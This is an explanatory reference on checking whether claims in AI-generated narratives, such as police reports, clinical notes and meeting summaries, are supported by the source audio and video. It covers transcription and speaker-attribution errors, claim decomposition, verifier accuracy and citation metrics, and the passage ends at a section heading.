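# Checking that each claim in a narrative generated from a long recording is supported by the recording

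## What it means for a narrative to be grounded in a recording

AI systems now turn hours of audio and video into continuous texts, or *narratives*, such as police reports, clinical notes, meeting summaries and articles. A narrative is grounded when each statement in it follows from something a person could see or hear in the recording. Checking a narrative means testing each statement against the recording. This is urgent because false statements in generated text are usually as well written as true ones, but people who build and use these systems disagree about how to do it.

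In *AI is writing police reports*, Fradella and White (2026) recount a case that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. The case involved Draft One, an Axon tool that uses AI to transcribe body-camera audio and write a police report for an officer to edit and approve. The tool wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against" a woman's life. The officer who reviewed the footage found that the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". Police caught the error because they were testing the tool on a past case. Hundreds of US police departments already use Draft One. Police reports guide charges and plea negotiations, so a false claim like this one could do a lot of damage before anyone checked the footage.

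### From the recording to the page

In most of these systems, *speech recognition* converts the recorded speech to text, *diarization* identifies who spoke when, and a language model writes the narrative from the labelled transcript. The language model receives only text, so earlier mistakes reach it as ordinary input. The words "no threats" could have been lost when software transcribed the woman's speech or when the language model wrote the narrative. Checking the narrative against the transcript would catch the language model's error but not the transcription error.

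Some errors begin before any of this software runs. Mustafa and Husain (2026) point out in *From Weapons to Events*, a study of AI on police video, that a body-camera recording is partial, noisy and shot from the officer's viewpoint, and that publishers often trim it before release. No later step can restore what the microphone missed. The microphone also picks up things that nobody meant for the record. The Associated Press (2024) reported that when an Oklahoma City sergeant and a police dog searched for suspects for nearly an hour, Draft One worked from all the sounds and radio chatter on the sergeant's camera.

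Speech recognition can drop, add or swap words, and one wrong word is sometimes enough to make the narrative contradict the recording. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) mixed background noise into 272 simulated medical consultations and ran the clean and noisy versions through the same speech recogniser and language model. They froze the model's settings so that they could trace differences between the two resulting notes back to the noise. In one example, a patient says that they don't see a larger circular rash, but the noisy transcript loses the negation and the note records the symptom as present. In other examples, three or four flights of stairs become three or four steps, two hours of pain become two days, and a sentence about taking metformin, a diabetes drug, is added for a patient with an aching ankle. *Word error rate*, the usual measure of such mistakes, counts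 all words equally. Steady noise raised it by only 0.71 percentage points but doubled the share of unsafe notes. The language model was instructed to support safety-critical statements with word-for-word quotes from the transcript, but this gives little protection when the transcript itself is wrong. *WER is Unaware* (2025) gives a similar example from an eye consultation, in which "not painful" becomes "painful".

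Diarization adds another kind of error, *speaker misattribution*, in which words that may be transcribed perfectly are assigned to the wrong person. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), a study of meeting transcripts, distinguishes missing words, which leave less information in the record, from misattributed words, which can attach a fact or a commitment to the wrong person. In a police file, one person's threat could appear as another's.

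A language model can make errors even when the transcript and speaker labels are perfect. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) lists ways that meeting assistants depart from their transcripts. An assistant may present a tentative discussion as a decision, or give someone a task and a due date that nobody assigned. It may refer to "all three constraints" when the speakers mentioned two, or supply a reason for a person's objection that the person never gave. Vague remarks are especially risky because the model tends to replace "this" or "too great" with a confident interpretation. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a similar list for dialogue summaries, adds *wrong linking*, where every item in the summary occurs in the conversation but the summary connects the wrong ones.

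Deployed products make errors of this kind too. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes, which are products that draft clinical notes from consultations, on the same 142 consultations. Two of the three recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. On one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note has a physical-examination section describing the rash. The rash did come up in the conversation, but the note is wrong to put it under that heading, which a later reader takes to mean that a clinician looked at it. In another consultation the clinician explicitly took back a treatment, but two products recorded it as given.

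Systems differ in how much of a recording they use. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group) describes Draft One as a ChatGPT variant that processes body-camera audio but not video. Newer models accept images and sound together, which lets them describe more, but their descriptions still need checking. Mustafa and Husain tested three of these models and a hybrid system of their own on 27 published UK police recordings totaling 118 minutes. The hybrid did best on most measures, yet the footage did not support 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker role.

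### Cutting a narrative into claims

The usual unit to check is the *claim*, the smallest statement in a narrative that can be right or wrong on its own. Some papers call it an "atomic fact". A whole sentence is awkward to check because part of it can be right and part wrong.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, set out a typical procedure for text about video and audio. They first set aside sentences that describe nothing observable in the source, such as a conclusion beginning with "Therefore". They split each remaining sentence into claims and replace the pronouns in each claim with the names they stand for, which the literature calls *decontextualization*. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an easy example, a sentence stating that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and that he received the Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting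 it at "and" leaves a second claim that begins "He received the Nobel Prize". A rule flags this claim because the name is missing, and a repair step replaces "He" with "Albert Einstein".

Naming the person in a claim may not be enough to make it checkable. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. Changing "he" to "George Harrison" doesn't solve the problem, because everyone who reaches 26 was 25 at some time. The sentence stands by itself only if it also gives the occasion, which was the release of his album "Wonderwall Music". This problem comes up constantly with recordings, because a claim like "The valve was closed" may be true at minute ten and false at minute thirty.

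Replacing pronouns can also introduce errors. If three people are talking and the splitter misidentifies who "he" was, it produces a claim that the narrative never made, and the checker tests that claim instead. Sometimes a pronoun has no identifiable referent. The check in *TriQua* (2026) allows for this. A claim fails if it contains a word such as "this" or "they" that the source would have made clear, and passes if the source is equally vague. That seems the right rule for recorded speech, because listeners often can't tell exactly what a speaker is referring to.

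### When a claim is supported

A *span* is a stretch of the recording or transcript with a start and an end time. A claim is *supported* if someone who saw or heard the span would agree that the claim follows from it. This test goes back to Rashkin and colleagues, who ask whether an ordinary hearer would agree to the statement "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim. They leave open how confident the hearer must be. They also allow some reasoning. For example, if the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, a hearer may accept that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. Mustafa and Husain chose a strict rule for borderline cases, counting partly supported and uncertain events as unsupported.

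*Entailment* is a narrower idea. A piece of evidence entails a claim if the claim must be true when the evidence is accurate. Much of the difficulty is in knowing whether the evidence is accurate. A transcript that is missing the word "not" entails the opposite of what the speaker said, and a checker who has only the transcript won't notice the error.

Whether a recording supports a claim is also a separate question from whether the claim is true. Mustafa and Husain describe a supported event as "faithful to the record, not necessarily to what happened". If the ABC draft had stated that the woman denied any threats, the recording would have supported it, whatever had happened before the police arrived. "The manager said the pump was safe" needs only the manager's words as evidence, but shortening it to "The pump was safe" presents an opinion as fact. *DIAL-SUMMER* counts this as a separate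 error, *viewpoint distortion*, because a summary that presents everything the speakers said as true also presents their mistakes as fact. A looser reader of "According to P, s" might accept the version without the speaker. The stricter reading is surely better for police reports and medical notes, which are often meant to separate what someone said from what was true.

An *omission* is something that the recording established but the narrative leaves out. Checking claims one by one cannot find it, because there is no claim to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and asked language models to score them against the transcript. Eight designs of automated judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the note with the error from the one without it when the error was an added or altered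 fact, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing, where 0.5 is chance. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in the published audits of AI-written notes that the paper compares, though only 23.1% in its own census. A system can also achieve a low rate of unsupported claims by claiming very little. Mustafa and Husain therefore read their unsupported rate alongside a measure of how many real events each system found.

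### Citations, verifiers and overlap

A *citation* is a pointer from a claim to one or more spans, and it sometimes names the channel, for example the audio from 0:42 to 0:46. Wan and colleagues score citations with three quantities. *Coverage* is the share of statements needing a citation that have one. *Recall* is the share of claims that their cited spans, taken together, fully entail. *Precision* is the share of citations that are relevant to the claim they accompany, so a writer who cites half the recording for every claim will score poorly on it. Precision can be misleadingly low because citations belong to sentences, and each claim inherits all the citations of the sentence it came from. If a sentence makes two claims and carries one citation for each, there are four pairs of claim and citation, of which two are relevant, so precision is 50% even though each citation is relevant to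 its intended claim.

Precision and recall also describe how well a *verifier*, a model that decides whether evidence supports a claim, separates supported claims from unsupported ones. Mustafa and Husain had two people label 100 reported events against the footage without seeing the verifier's answers. The people settled on 75 supported events and 25 unsupported ones. The verifier rejected 27 events, including 24 of the 25 unsupported ones. Its precision on unsupported events was therefore 24 out of 27, or 88.9%, and its recall was 24 out of 25, or 96%. The three supported events it rejected would take up some of a reviewer's time. The unsupported event it accepted is a more serious mistake, since it would enter the record marked as verified.

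*Temporal overlap*, or temporal IoU (intersection over union), measures how well two spans agree:

temporal overlap = time the two spans share ÷ time they cover together

If the cited span is 60–90 seconds and the true span is 75–105 seconds, they share 15 seconds (75 to 90) and together cover 45 seconds (60 to 105), so their overlap is 15 ÷ 45, or 0.33. Mustafa and Husain count a predicted event as a match if its overlap is at least 0.3 and its label is right, so this pair would just pass with the right label. A citation much longer than the true span scores low even when it contains all of it. For example, a citation of 60–120 seconds and a true span of 80–90 seconds have an overlap of only 10 ÷ 60, or 0.17, although a reader who played the cited minute would hear all of the evidence.

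### An invented inspection

This reference uses one invented example throughout. A camera records an engineer and a manager inspecting a site for 40 minutes. A model generates a narrative that makes four claims.

| Claim in the narrative | What happened in the recording | Supported by the recording? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "The engineer signed off the pump." | The engineer said "I did not sign off the pump"; the transcript lost "not". | No |
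| 2. "The engineer said it could run anyway." | The manager said it. | No |
| 3. "The valve was closed." | The closed valve is visible on video; nobody mentions it. | Yes |
| 4. "The manager asked for a written report." (cited to 05:10) | The manager asked for it at 35:40. | Yes, but not at the cited time |

Someone who checks the narrative against the transcript will accept claim 1, which does not match the recording, and find no evidence for claim 3, which does. They can catch the error in claim 2 if the language model confused the manager with the engineer, but not if diarization put the manager's words under the engineer's name, because the transcript then contains the same error. Someone who searches the whole recording will find support for claim 4, but someone who plays only the cited moment will not.

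Suppose also that claims 1 to 3 each cite the span where the matter actually occurs, and that claim 3 names the video channel. Coverage is then four out of four. The recording supports two of the four claims. Citation recall is one out of four, because only the valve claim follows from its own citation.

There are four views on how to check a narrative generated from a long recording. The first is to compare it with the transcript, which is quick to search and easy to quote. The second is to check it against the audio and video, because the transcript may itself be wrong. The third is that the system should link each claim to a time span as it writes, so that nobody has to search for the evidence later. The fourth is that a responsible person has to review the text and answer for it. People often combine these views in practice, but their supporters disagree about whether a cited timestamp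 shows that a claim is supported, whether the narrative attributes words to the right speaker, and whether automated verifiers catch errors that people miss.

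## The case for checking claims against the transcript

A transcript's main attraction is that people and software can search it. At 150 words a minute, a transcript of the 40-minute inspection is about 6,000 words long. A reviewer who wants to know whether the manager asked for a written report can search for "report" and read the lines around each hit. Finding the same moment in the recording means scrubbing through it. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, note that a reader can check a claim against a web page in seconds, while a video may run for hours and has no equivalent search for spoken words. They conclude that users have almost no realistic chance of verifying claims that cite videos.

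Checking text is also cheap and fast. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the price of one commercial verifier at about five cents per thousand claims, so checking a report with 200 claims would cost about a cent. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a language model checked summaries of 522 customer-support cases about 15 times faster than human annotators.

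Verifiers for text also have the longest history. The "According to P, s" test of Rashkin and colleagues is part of a 2021 framework for human annotators called Attributable to Identified Sources. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, uses an entailment model to test whether cited passages support the sentences that cite them. FActScore, published the same year by Min and colleagues, cuts generated text into atomic facts and scores each against a knowledge base. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes such judgments as precise and auditable, but only where a suitable reference exists. For a narrative generated from a recording, the transcript can be that reference.

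### From claim to verdict

The procedure starts by extracting claims from the narrative. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model do this in a fixed order: select what is verifiable in a sentence, restore its context, identify the relationships within it, and split it. The model may also stop and report that the sentence has no verifiable claim or that it cannot restore the context, which is better than guessing. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) adds that each claim must keep the details that affect its truth, such as negations, quantities and conditions, and that a causal link is a separate claim. "The manager asked for a report because the pump was noisy" therefore gives three claims, and a transcript could easily support the request and the noise but not the causal link between them.

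*Don't Scroll Back* allows the model to use only the generated summary when it replaces pronouns. If the model could look up names in the transcript, it might silently correct a mistake in the narrative before anyone checked it. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello apply a related rule to the language models that judge their claims. If the surrounding text is about Python, the judge should read "It is slow" as "Python is slow", but it must not treat that text as evidence that Python is slow.

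Utterances in the transcript also need their context restored. *Enhance Incomplete Utterance Restoration by Joint Learning Token Extraction and Text Generation* (2022) cites earlier work finding that over 70% of utterances in conversations refer back to something or leave words out. For example, "Yes, by Friday" can't support a claim unless it is read with the question before it.

Next, software retrieves the passages most likely to contain the evidence. It usually cuts the transcript into overlapping windows so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello used 300-word windows with a 50-word overlap when they measured how close claims were to transcripts. Each window starts 250 words after the last, so a transcript of N words needs (N − 50) ÷ 250 windows, rounded up. The 40-minute inspection needs 24 windows, and a four-hour recording needs 144.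 A model converts the claim and each window into vectors, and the software ranks the windows by *cosine similarity*, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way.

A verifier then tests whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. As *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) explains, entailment models treat the source as a premise and the generated text as a hypothesis. They need little compute, but can wrongly accept false statements that stay on the source's topic. Many verifiers merge "contradicts" and "neither" into "unsupported". This loses useful information, because a contradiction usually means that the narrative is wrong, while "neither" may only mean that the evidence is elsewhere.

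The last step is to combine the verdicts. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a verifier, sold by their own company, that has several models check each part of a claim. A claim passes only if its parts pass, and evidence against a claim counts only when two models agree. This reduces false alarms, but the system catches slightly fewer unsupported claims than its strictest model alone. Verdicts from different passages also need combining. The obvious rule is to accept a claim if any passage entails it, which works unless a speaker later retracts the statement.

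### What changes when the recording is hours long

Verifiers may be less accurate when given the whole transcript instead of retrieved passages. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell as the input grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), even though the evidence was always present. Two of the models did worst at 4,000 tokens and then partly recovered. *SynClaimEval* (2025) reports that training verifiers on longer source texts, up to 16,000 tokens, improved their performance. But 16,000 tokens is only about 80 minutes of speech, so neither result covers a recording of several hours.

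Retrieval is also difficult because the evidence for a claim may lie in several places. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, found that accuracy fell more clearly when the evidence pages were far apart than when there were more of them. Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses*, observe that in conversations, too, different speakers may contribute parts of a claim at different turns, and that the parts can be checked only when combined. Suppose one person says that repairs can't begin until a part arrives, and an hour later another says that the part will come on Thursday. Together these statements support "Repairs cannot begin before Thursday", but no single 300-word window contains both.

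Chun and colleagues also tested whether the order of turns matters. They gave a text-only verifier either the 15 seconds before a claim or the full dialogue. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.680 with the short context and 0.714 with the full one. Shuffling the other turns lowered these to 0.659 and 0.704. The differences are small, the dialogues average only about 36 seconds, and the labels record whether claims are true rather than whether the dialogue supports them. Still, a method that extracts windows from a transcript and discards their order loses some evidence.

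Order matters most when speakers correct themselves. In conversation, Chun and colleagues write, "a first mention is rarely the final form". Fox and colleagues found notes that included a treatment the clinician had taken back, and a verifier that stops at the first supporting passage would approve them. *Jarvis* (2026), a speech agent that follows people as they discuss a document, treats an earlier misstatement as resolved only when someone has stated the correct fact. Returning to the topic or saying that one can't remember doesn't count. A transcript verifier could apply the same rule by searching everything after a supporting passage for a replacement.

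Sarcasm is harder because the evidence is often in the voice. People who can't hear the speaker often take sarcasm literally, according to research that Chun and colleagues review. Sometimes the words are enough. *A New Dataset for Natural Language Inference from Code-mixed Conversations* (2020) includes examples that a model can judge correctly only by recognizing sarcasm in the text. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave their judges a label for claims that misread sarcasm or tone, but their published breakdown of errors lists no such claims. There may have been none, though judges who see only text would miss many of them anyway.

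Speakers also leave sentences unfinished and assume that others will fill in the rest. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses the term *circumstantial inference* for details that nobody stated but that the circumstances suggest. Whether a verifier accepts these details depends on its instructions. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello let their judges infer hiking from walking and woods, but never a missing number or color. That rule is sensible for search results, but a police report probably needs a stricter one.

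### How well text verifiers perform

The main public ranking of text verifiers is LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The test set contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, with human labels for whether a source document supports each one. The ranking uses *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected) ÷ 2

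A verifier that accepts every claim scores 50%, however rare the unsupported claims are. In November 2026 the best systems scored just under 80%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.5% for theirs, level with the best published system, and the top five published systems were within about a point of each other. A small verifier can match a much larger one. *ThinknCheck* (2026), a verifier with one billion parameters that writes out its reasoning, scored 78.1%, against 77.4% for a specialized model seven times as large. Without the reasoning, it scored 57.5%.

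Only two of the 11 datasets consist of summaries of recorded speech. Hobbs and Hinson's system did quite differently on them:

| Source of the claims | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast interviews | 91.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% |
| Public meetings | 88.1% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Average of all 11 datasets | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

In the interview set, 172 of the 726 claims (24%) were unsupported. The system accepted about 506 supported claims and 72 unsupported ones, so about one in eight of the claims it accepted was unsupported. Halving the error rate is useful, but the remaining text isn't safe to file unread. The sources are also short for recordings. Hobbs and Hinson's longest group starts at 800 words, or about five minutes of speech. Accuracy in that group was 77.4%, compared with 81.0% for sources under 200 words, although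 the group from 400 to 799 words had the lowest accuracy.

Verifiers with similar average accuracy can make different mistakes. Do Rosario and Atef tested Jev, the five-cent verifier, and GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable general model, on 495 claims. Their balanced accuracies were 73.3% and 73.8%, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra accepted 14.1%. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, or less than two dollars for a 200-claim report, which is surely worth paying when the report could affect a prosecution or a patient's medication.

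Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, made the errors harder to spot. They took sound summaries from ten domains, including podcasts and sales calls, and had language models introduce a mistake into each by replacing one stretch of text. They then removed edits that simply changed a date or number or swapped a word for its antonym. On an equal mix of altered and sound summaries, the best model classified 73.7% correctly, and every model misclassified the same 60 altered summaries as sound. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

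No verifier should be expected to reach 100%, because people also disagree about whether a claim is supported. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two annotators judged whether a meeting transcript supported each fact in generated minutes, and they agreed about 91% of the time. Their instructions treated support and importance as separate questions, so a fact such as "The meeting lasted two hours" could be supported even if it didn't belong in the minutes.

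Some systems check summaries against a list drawn from the transcript rather than the transcript itself. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a method from Cisco in which models first turn the transcript into a structured list of topics, points and decisions, and other models then compare each summary with that list. The same test is easy to rerun whenever the product changes, but a true detail that the list omits can look like an invention. Across 114 meetings, the highest average accuracy was 0.583, and it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the summaries and how much from the list.

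### Looking for typed errors in meeting summaries

A checker can also compare the whole summary with the transcript at once, which makes it possible to look for omissions too. In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) collected 200 automatic summaries of business, academic and parliamentary meetings, whose transcripts averaged about 9,070 words. Annotators marked each summary for nine types of error: redundancy, incoherence, poor language, partial omission, total omission, wrong reference (including misattributed statements), hallucination, wrong structure and irrelevance. They found errors in 169 of the summaries. The annotators' agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

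Kirstein and colleagues then used GPT-4 Turbo to check whether each summary contained each type of error. They compared one request covering all nine types with a separate request for each, with and without asking the model to explain its reasoning. Separate requests with explanations worked best. The average rate of missed errors was 3.4%, compared with 30.0% for a single request with explanations. A likely reason is that the single request requires the model to apply nine definitions to a long transcript at once.

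With the better method, accuracy ranged from 72.0% for hallucination to 95.5% for redundancy. Some errors were so common that always answering "yes" would also score well, so these figures need to be compared with that baseline. For wrong references, the model scored 91.5% and always answering "yes" would have scored 19.0%, so the model was clearly detecting something. For total omissions, the figures were 90.0% and 81.0%. For hallucination, the error that matters most here, they were 72.0% and 62.0%, a small gain.

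A follow-up, *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024), introduced an evaluator called MESA. It handles one error type at a time in three steps: list every passage that might contain the error, decide whether each does and how serious it is, and score the summary from 0 to 5. Several copies of the model can challenge one another's answers, and feedback from human ratings can correct overly harsh scoring. The three steps raised balanced accuracy on hallucination from 71.0% to 77.6%. With discussion and feedback added, MESA's scores tracked the annotators' judgments fairly well for repetition (an absolute correlation of 0.69), but only weakly for hallucination (0.33) and omission (0.27).

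Later work has made more progress on some errors than on others. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) adapted MESA to judge whether a summary suits a particular reader. Its agreement with people was good, at least 0.74 on Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure), but suitability for a reader is a different question from whether the recording supports each claim. The automated judges that Fox and colleagues tested in 2026 were still close to chance on omissions.

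### Claims generated from retrieved videos

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello used transcripts to check claims from a system that finds its own recordings. They sent 2,109 medical, economic and general questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched YouTube and answered with claims citing particular videos. They kept 11,943 pairs of a claim and a single cited video and transcribed the videos with Whisper, a speech recognition model. Three language models then compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date, and labelled it "supported" or one of six kinds of failure, such as "contradicted", "overstated" and "unverifiable".

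The share of unsupported claims depended heavily on the judge. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast put it between 3.7% and 6.5%, depending on the subject, and GPT-5.2 between 12.2% and 18.7%. Most of the difference came from exaggerated claims. GPT-5.2 classed 60% to 66% of the claims it failed as overstated, while the other two mostly found specific details, such as names and numbers, that were not in the text. Outright contradictions were a minority of the failures for all three. A percentage of unsupported claims is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule for borderline cases.

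The study also looked for signs of an unsupported claim. *Noun overlap* is the share of a claim's noun phrases that appear word for word in the video's text. *Transcript similarity* is the highest cosine similarity between the claim and any 300-word window. The researchers fitted logistic regressions, in which a one-unit increase in a feature multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, where β is the feature's coefficient. With the other features held constant, the coefficients for noun overlap ran from about −1.6 to −3.1, so going from no overlap to complete overlap divided the odds of failure by 5 to 21. The coefficients for transcript similarity ran from −2.1 to −11.6, so an increase of 0.1 cut the odds by 19% to 69%. Longer claims failed more often.

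This could help a reviewer decide which claims to read first, but it can't replace the verdict. According to one video, nail changes become less *frequent* with each finger from the thumb onward, but Gemini's claim was that they become less *severe*. Nearly all the words match, and Grok accepted the claim.

The result is also partly circular because the judges saw only text. They would reject a claim based on something visible in the video, and such a claim would naturally share few words with the transcript. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello tested this by also giving Gemini 3 Flash the video for a sample of claims, half of which had been judged supported and half unsupported. It accepted 624 of the 997 claims it processed, about 125 more than the half originally judged supported. That suggests that up to a quarter of the rejections in the sample were due to checking text alone, although most of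 the rejected claims remained unsupported.

### The four claims from the inspection

The transcript method gives these verdicts on the invented inspection:

| Claim | Passage that the search finds | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The engineer signed off the pump. | The engineer's words, without "not" | Supported | No |
| 2. The engineer said it could run anyway. | The remark, under the manager's name | Unsupported | Yes |
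| 3. The valve was closed. | None | Unsupported | No |
| 4. The manager asked for a written report. | The request at 35:40 | Supported | Yes, but the citation still points to 05:10 |

The verdict on claim 2 holds only if the speaker labels are right.

Claim 1 is the most worrying case. It repeats the transcript almost word for word and would look like one of the safest claims in the narrative, so neither a better verifier nor the signs of trouble from the video study would help. Claim 3 is easier to manage. If the verifier reports that it found no evidence, rather than just "unsupported", a reviewer knows to check the video before deleting a true statement.

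### Correcting the transcript first

Defenders of the method reply that the problem with claim 1 lies in the transcript, which should be corrected before anything is checked against it. This needs to be done only once, because the corrected transcript can then be used to check every narrative generated from the recording. It can also help readers who never look at a narrative.

*Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a way to correct a transcript during a meeting. The speech recognizer flags a stretch that it probably got wrong, and the system asks the speaker to repeat it. A language model then rewrites only that stretch. The speaker's answer also goes through speech recognition and may contain new errors, so the model has to check whether it makes sense in context. After the meeting, a person could replay the flagged stretches instead.

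This would catch claim 1 only if the recognizer assigned low confidence to the relevant words. "I did sign off the pump" is an ordinary sentence, and nothing in the text suggests that a word is missing. Jiang and colleagues showed with noisy medical consultations that a transcript that looks nearly clean may still contain the error that matters. Correction also doesn't help with claim 3, because nobody mentioned the valve.

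Listening to the whole recording would find the missing "not", but for a four-hour recording this would take at least four hours and lose most of the time that using the transcript saves. A sensible compromise is to replay only the passages that the narrative relies on, starting with negations, names, numbers and doses. For the inspection, this would take a few minutes and would expose the error in claim 1. However, the checker would then be using the transcript as an index to the recording and taking the final evidence from the audio.

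## The case for checking claims against the audio and video

Supporters of this approach would check every claim against the audio and video, including claims that no reviewer would think to check. The transcript and the narrative are both model outputs, so comparing them shows only that one follows from the other. Video also captures gestures, objects and on-screen text, which even a perfect transcript leaves out.

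### What transcripts get wrong

Speech recognition still makes many errors on difficult recordings. Mustafa and Husain tested four systems on police body-camera footage and measured word error rates of 5.7%, 7.9%, 12.5% and 13.7%. At rates in that range, and assuming 150 words a minute, the transcript of the 40-minute inspection would contain about 340 to 820 errors. Most would be harmless, but a few could change a claim.

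The true rates may be higher, because the researchers excluded speech that their annotators couldn't make out. They also made the reference transcripts by correcting Whisper's output, which may favor systems that transcribe speech the way Whisper does. Speech recognition is probably also less accurate for some speakers than for others. Mustafa and Husain cite earlier research showing that errors differ between groups of speakers, but they recorded no demographic attributes and so couldn't test this on their own footage.

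Three of the systems had instructions to preserve negations, numbers, names and threats, and to write "[unclear]" instead of choosing the most plausible word. These instructions are sensible, but word error rate can't show whether they worked because it counts all words equally.

Speech recognition can also add text that corresponds to nothing in the audio. On noisy recordings, or in languages with little training data, it sometimes repeats the same words over and over. *CRAFT* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a system that answers questions about news events from videos, uses a filter to catch this. The filter discards a transcript of 20 or more tokens if fewer than 18% of them are distinct, if one token occurs at least eight times in a row, or if a single phrase makes up at least 40% of the transcript's three-token phrases.

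These rules suit news clips that last a minute or two. An ordinary 6,000-word conversation could easily contain fewer than 1,080 different words, so the 18% rule might discard a good transcript of a long recording. A fluent invented sentence is more dangerous because it looks like evidence, and none of the rules would catch it, though someone replaying the audio would.

### What transcripts leave out

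In *WikiVideo*, Martin, Kriz and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the evidence in news videos is in the sound and how much is on the screen. They took the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about events, split them into claims with a language model and corrected the claims by hand. Annotators watched related videos and recorded, for each claim and video, whether the audio, the on-screen text, other visual content or none of these supported the claim. In a pilot, the annotators' agreement was 0.767 on Krippendorff's alpha. Three of the researchers then rewrote the articles to keep only what the videos supported. The benchmark covers 57 events and 427 videos, which last about 80 seconds on average.

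An average event has 51.1 claims, and a claim can have support in several channels:

| Channel | Claims it supports, per event | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 25.0 | 49% |
| On-screen text | 28.5 | 56% |
| Other visual content | 18.3 | 36% |

A perfect transcript of each video could therefore support only about half of the claims. The result for on-screen text probably doesn't carry over to police or medical recordings. News clips often have captions with names, places and numbers, the kinds of facts that fill a Wikipedia introduction, but body-camera footage usually doesn't. The figure for other visual content is more relevant, and it is still over a third.

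News videos also make the problem look smaller than it is, because a narrator often describes what is on the screen. Martin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Findings of the MAGMaR 2026 Shared Task* that a transcript alone is often enough to write a reasonable article from a professional broadcast. Their newer version of the benchmark, WikiVideo25, therefore uses much more footage from participants and bystanders, in which nobody explains the scene. The closed valve in the inspection is likewise visible but not described. When a clinician examines a patient without commenting, the transcript also omits what the video shows.

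### Scoring a text against its videos

To compare systems, researchers need a way to turn judgments about individual claims into scores. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, propose a method called MiRAGE, which has two scores. *InfoF1* measures the information in a text and *CiteF1* measures its citations. Each combines a precision and a recall:

| Measure | Definition |
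|---|---|
| Information precision | Share of the text's claims that the evidence supports |
| Information recall | Share of the claims in a human-written reference article that the text contains |
| Citation precision | Share of the text's claims that their own cited videos support |
| Citation recall | Share of the reference claims that the text contains and credits to a video that supports them |

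In both cases, with precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Suppose a person writes a reference account of the inspection with four claims: the engineer refused to sign off the pump, the manager said it could run anyway, the valve was closed, and the manager asked for a written report. The recording supports two of the generated narrative's four claims, so the narrative's information precision is 0.5. The narrative contains two of the four reference claims, so its information recall is also 0.5, which makes its InfoF1 0.5.

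Citation precision would also be 0.5, even though the narrative cites the wrong time for the manager's request. MiRAGE checks whether the cited *video* supports a claim, and here there is only one video to cite. This works well for an article based on eight short clips, but a single long recording also needs a check of the cited times, such as the one Wan and colleagues use.

Evaluators can measure precision against the videos themselves or against text that people have written about them. Using text takes less work, but it penalizes true details that the writers left out. For example, a narrative may say "Smoke billowed from the tower" when the smoke is plainly visible in the video but no reference article mentions it.

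Martin and colleagues tested MiRAGE on ten topics, with articles from three systems for each. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. When people applied InfoF1 by hand, its rankings agreed fairly well with other people's ratings of overall quality (tau from 0.49 to 0.81). But the quality ratings hardly agreed with human judgments of whether the videos supported the claims (−0.06 to 0.23). The quality raters had read the reference article but hadn't watched the videos.

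ROUGE-L and BERTScore, two standard measures of how closely a text resembles a reference, also tracked the quality ratings well, but their tau values against the judgments of video support were −0.12 and 0.00, respectively. These numbers are rough because they come from ranking only three systems on ten topics. Still, they support the main argument for checking claims against the recording, which is that a text can score well against another text even when the footage doesn't support it.

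### Writing articles from many videos

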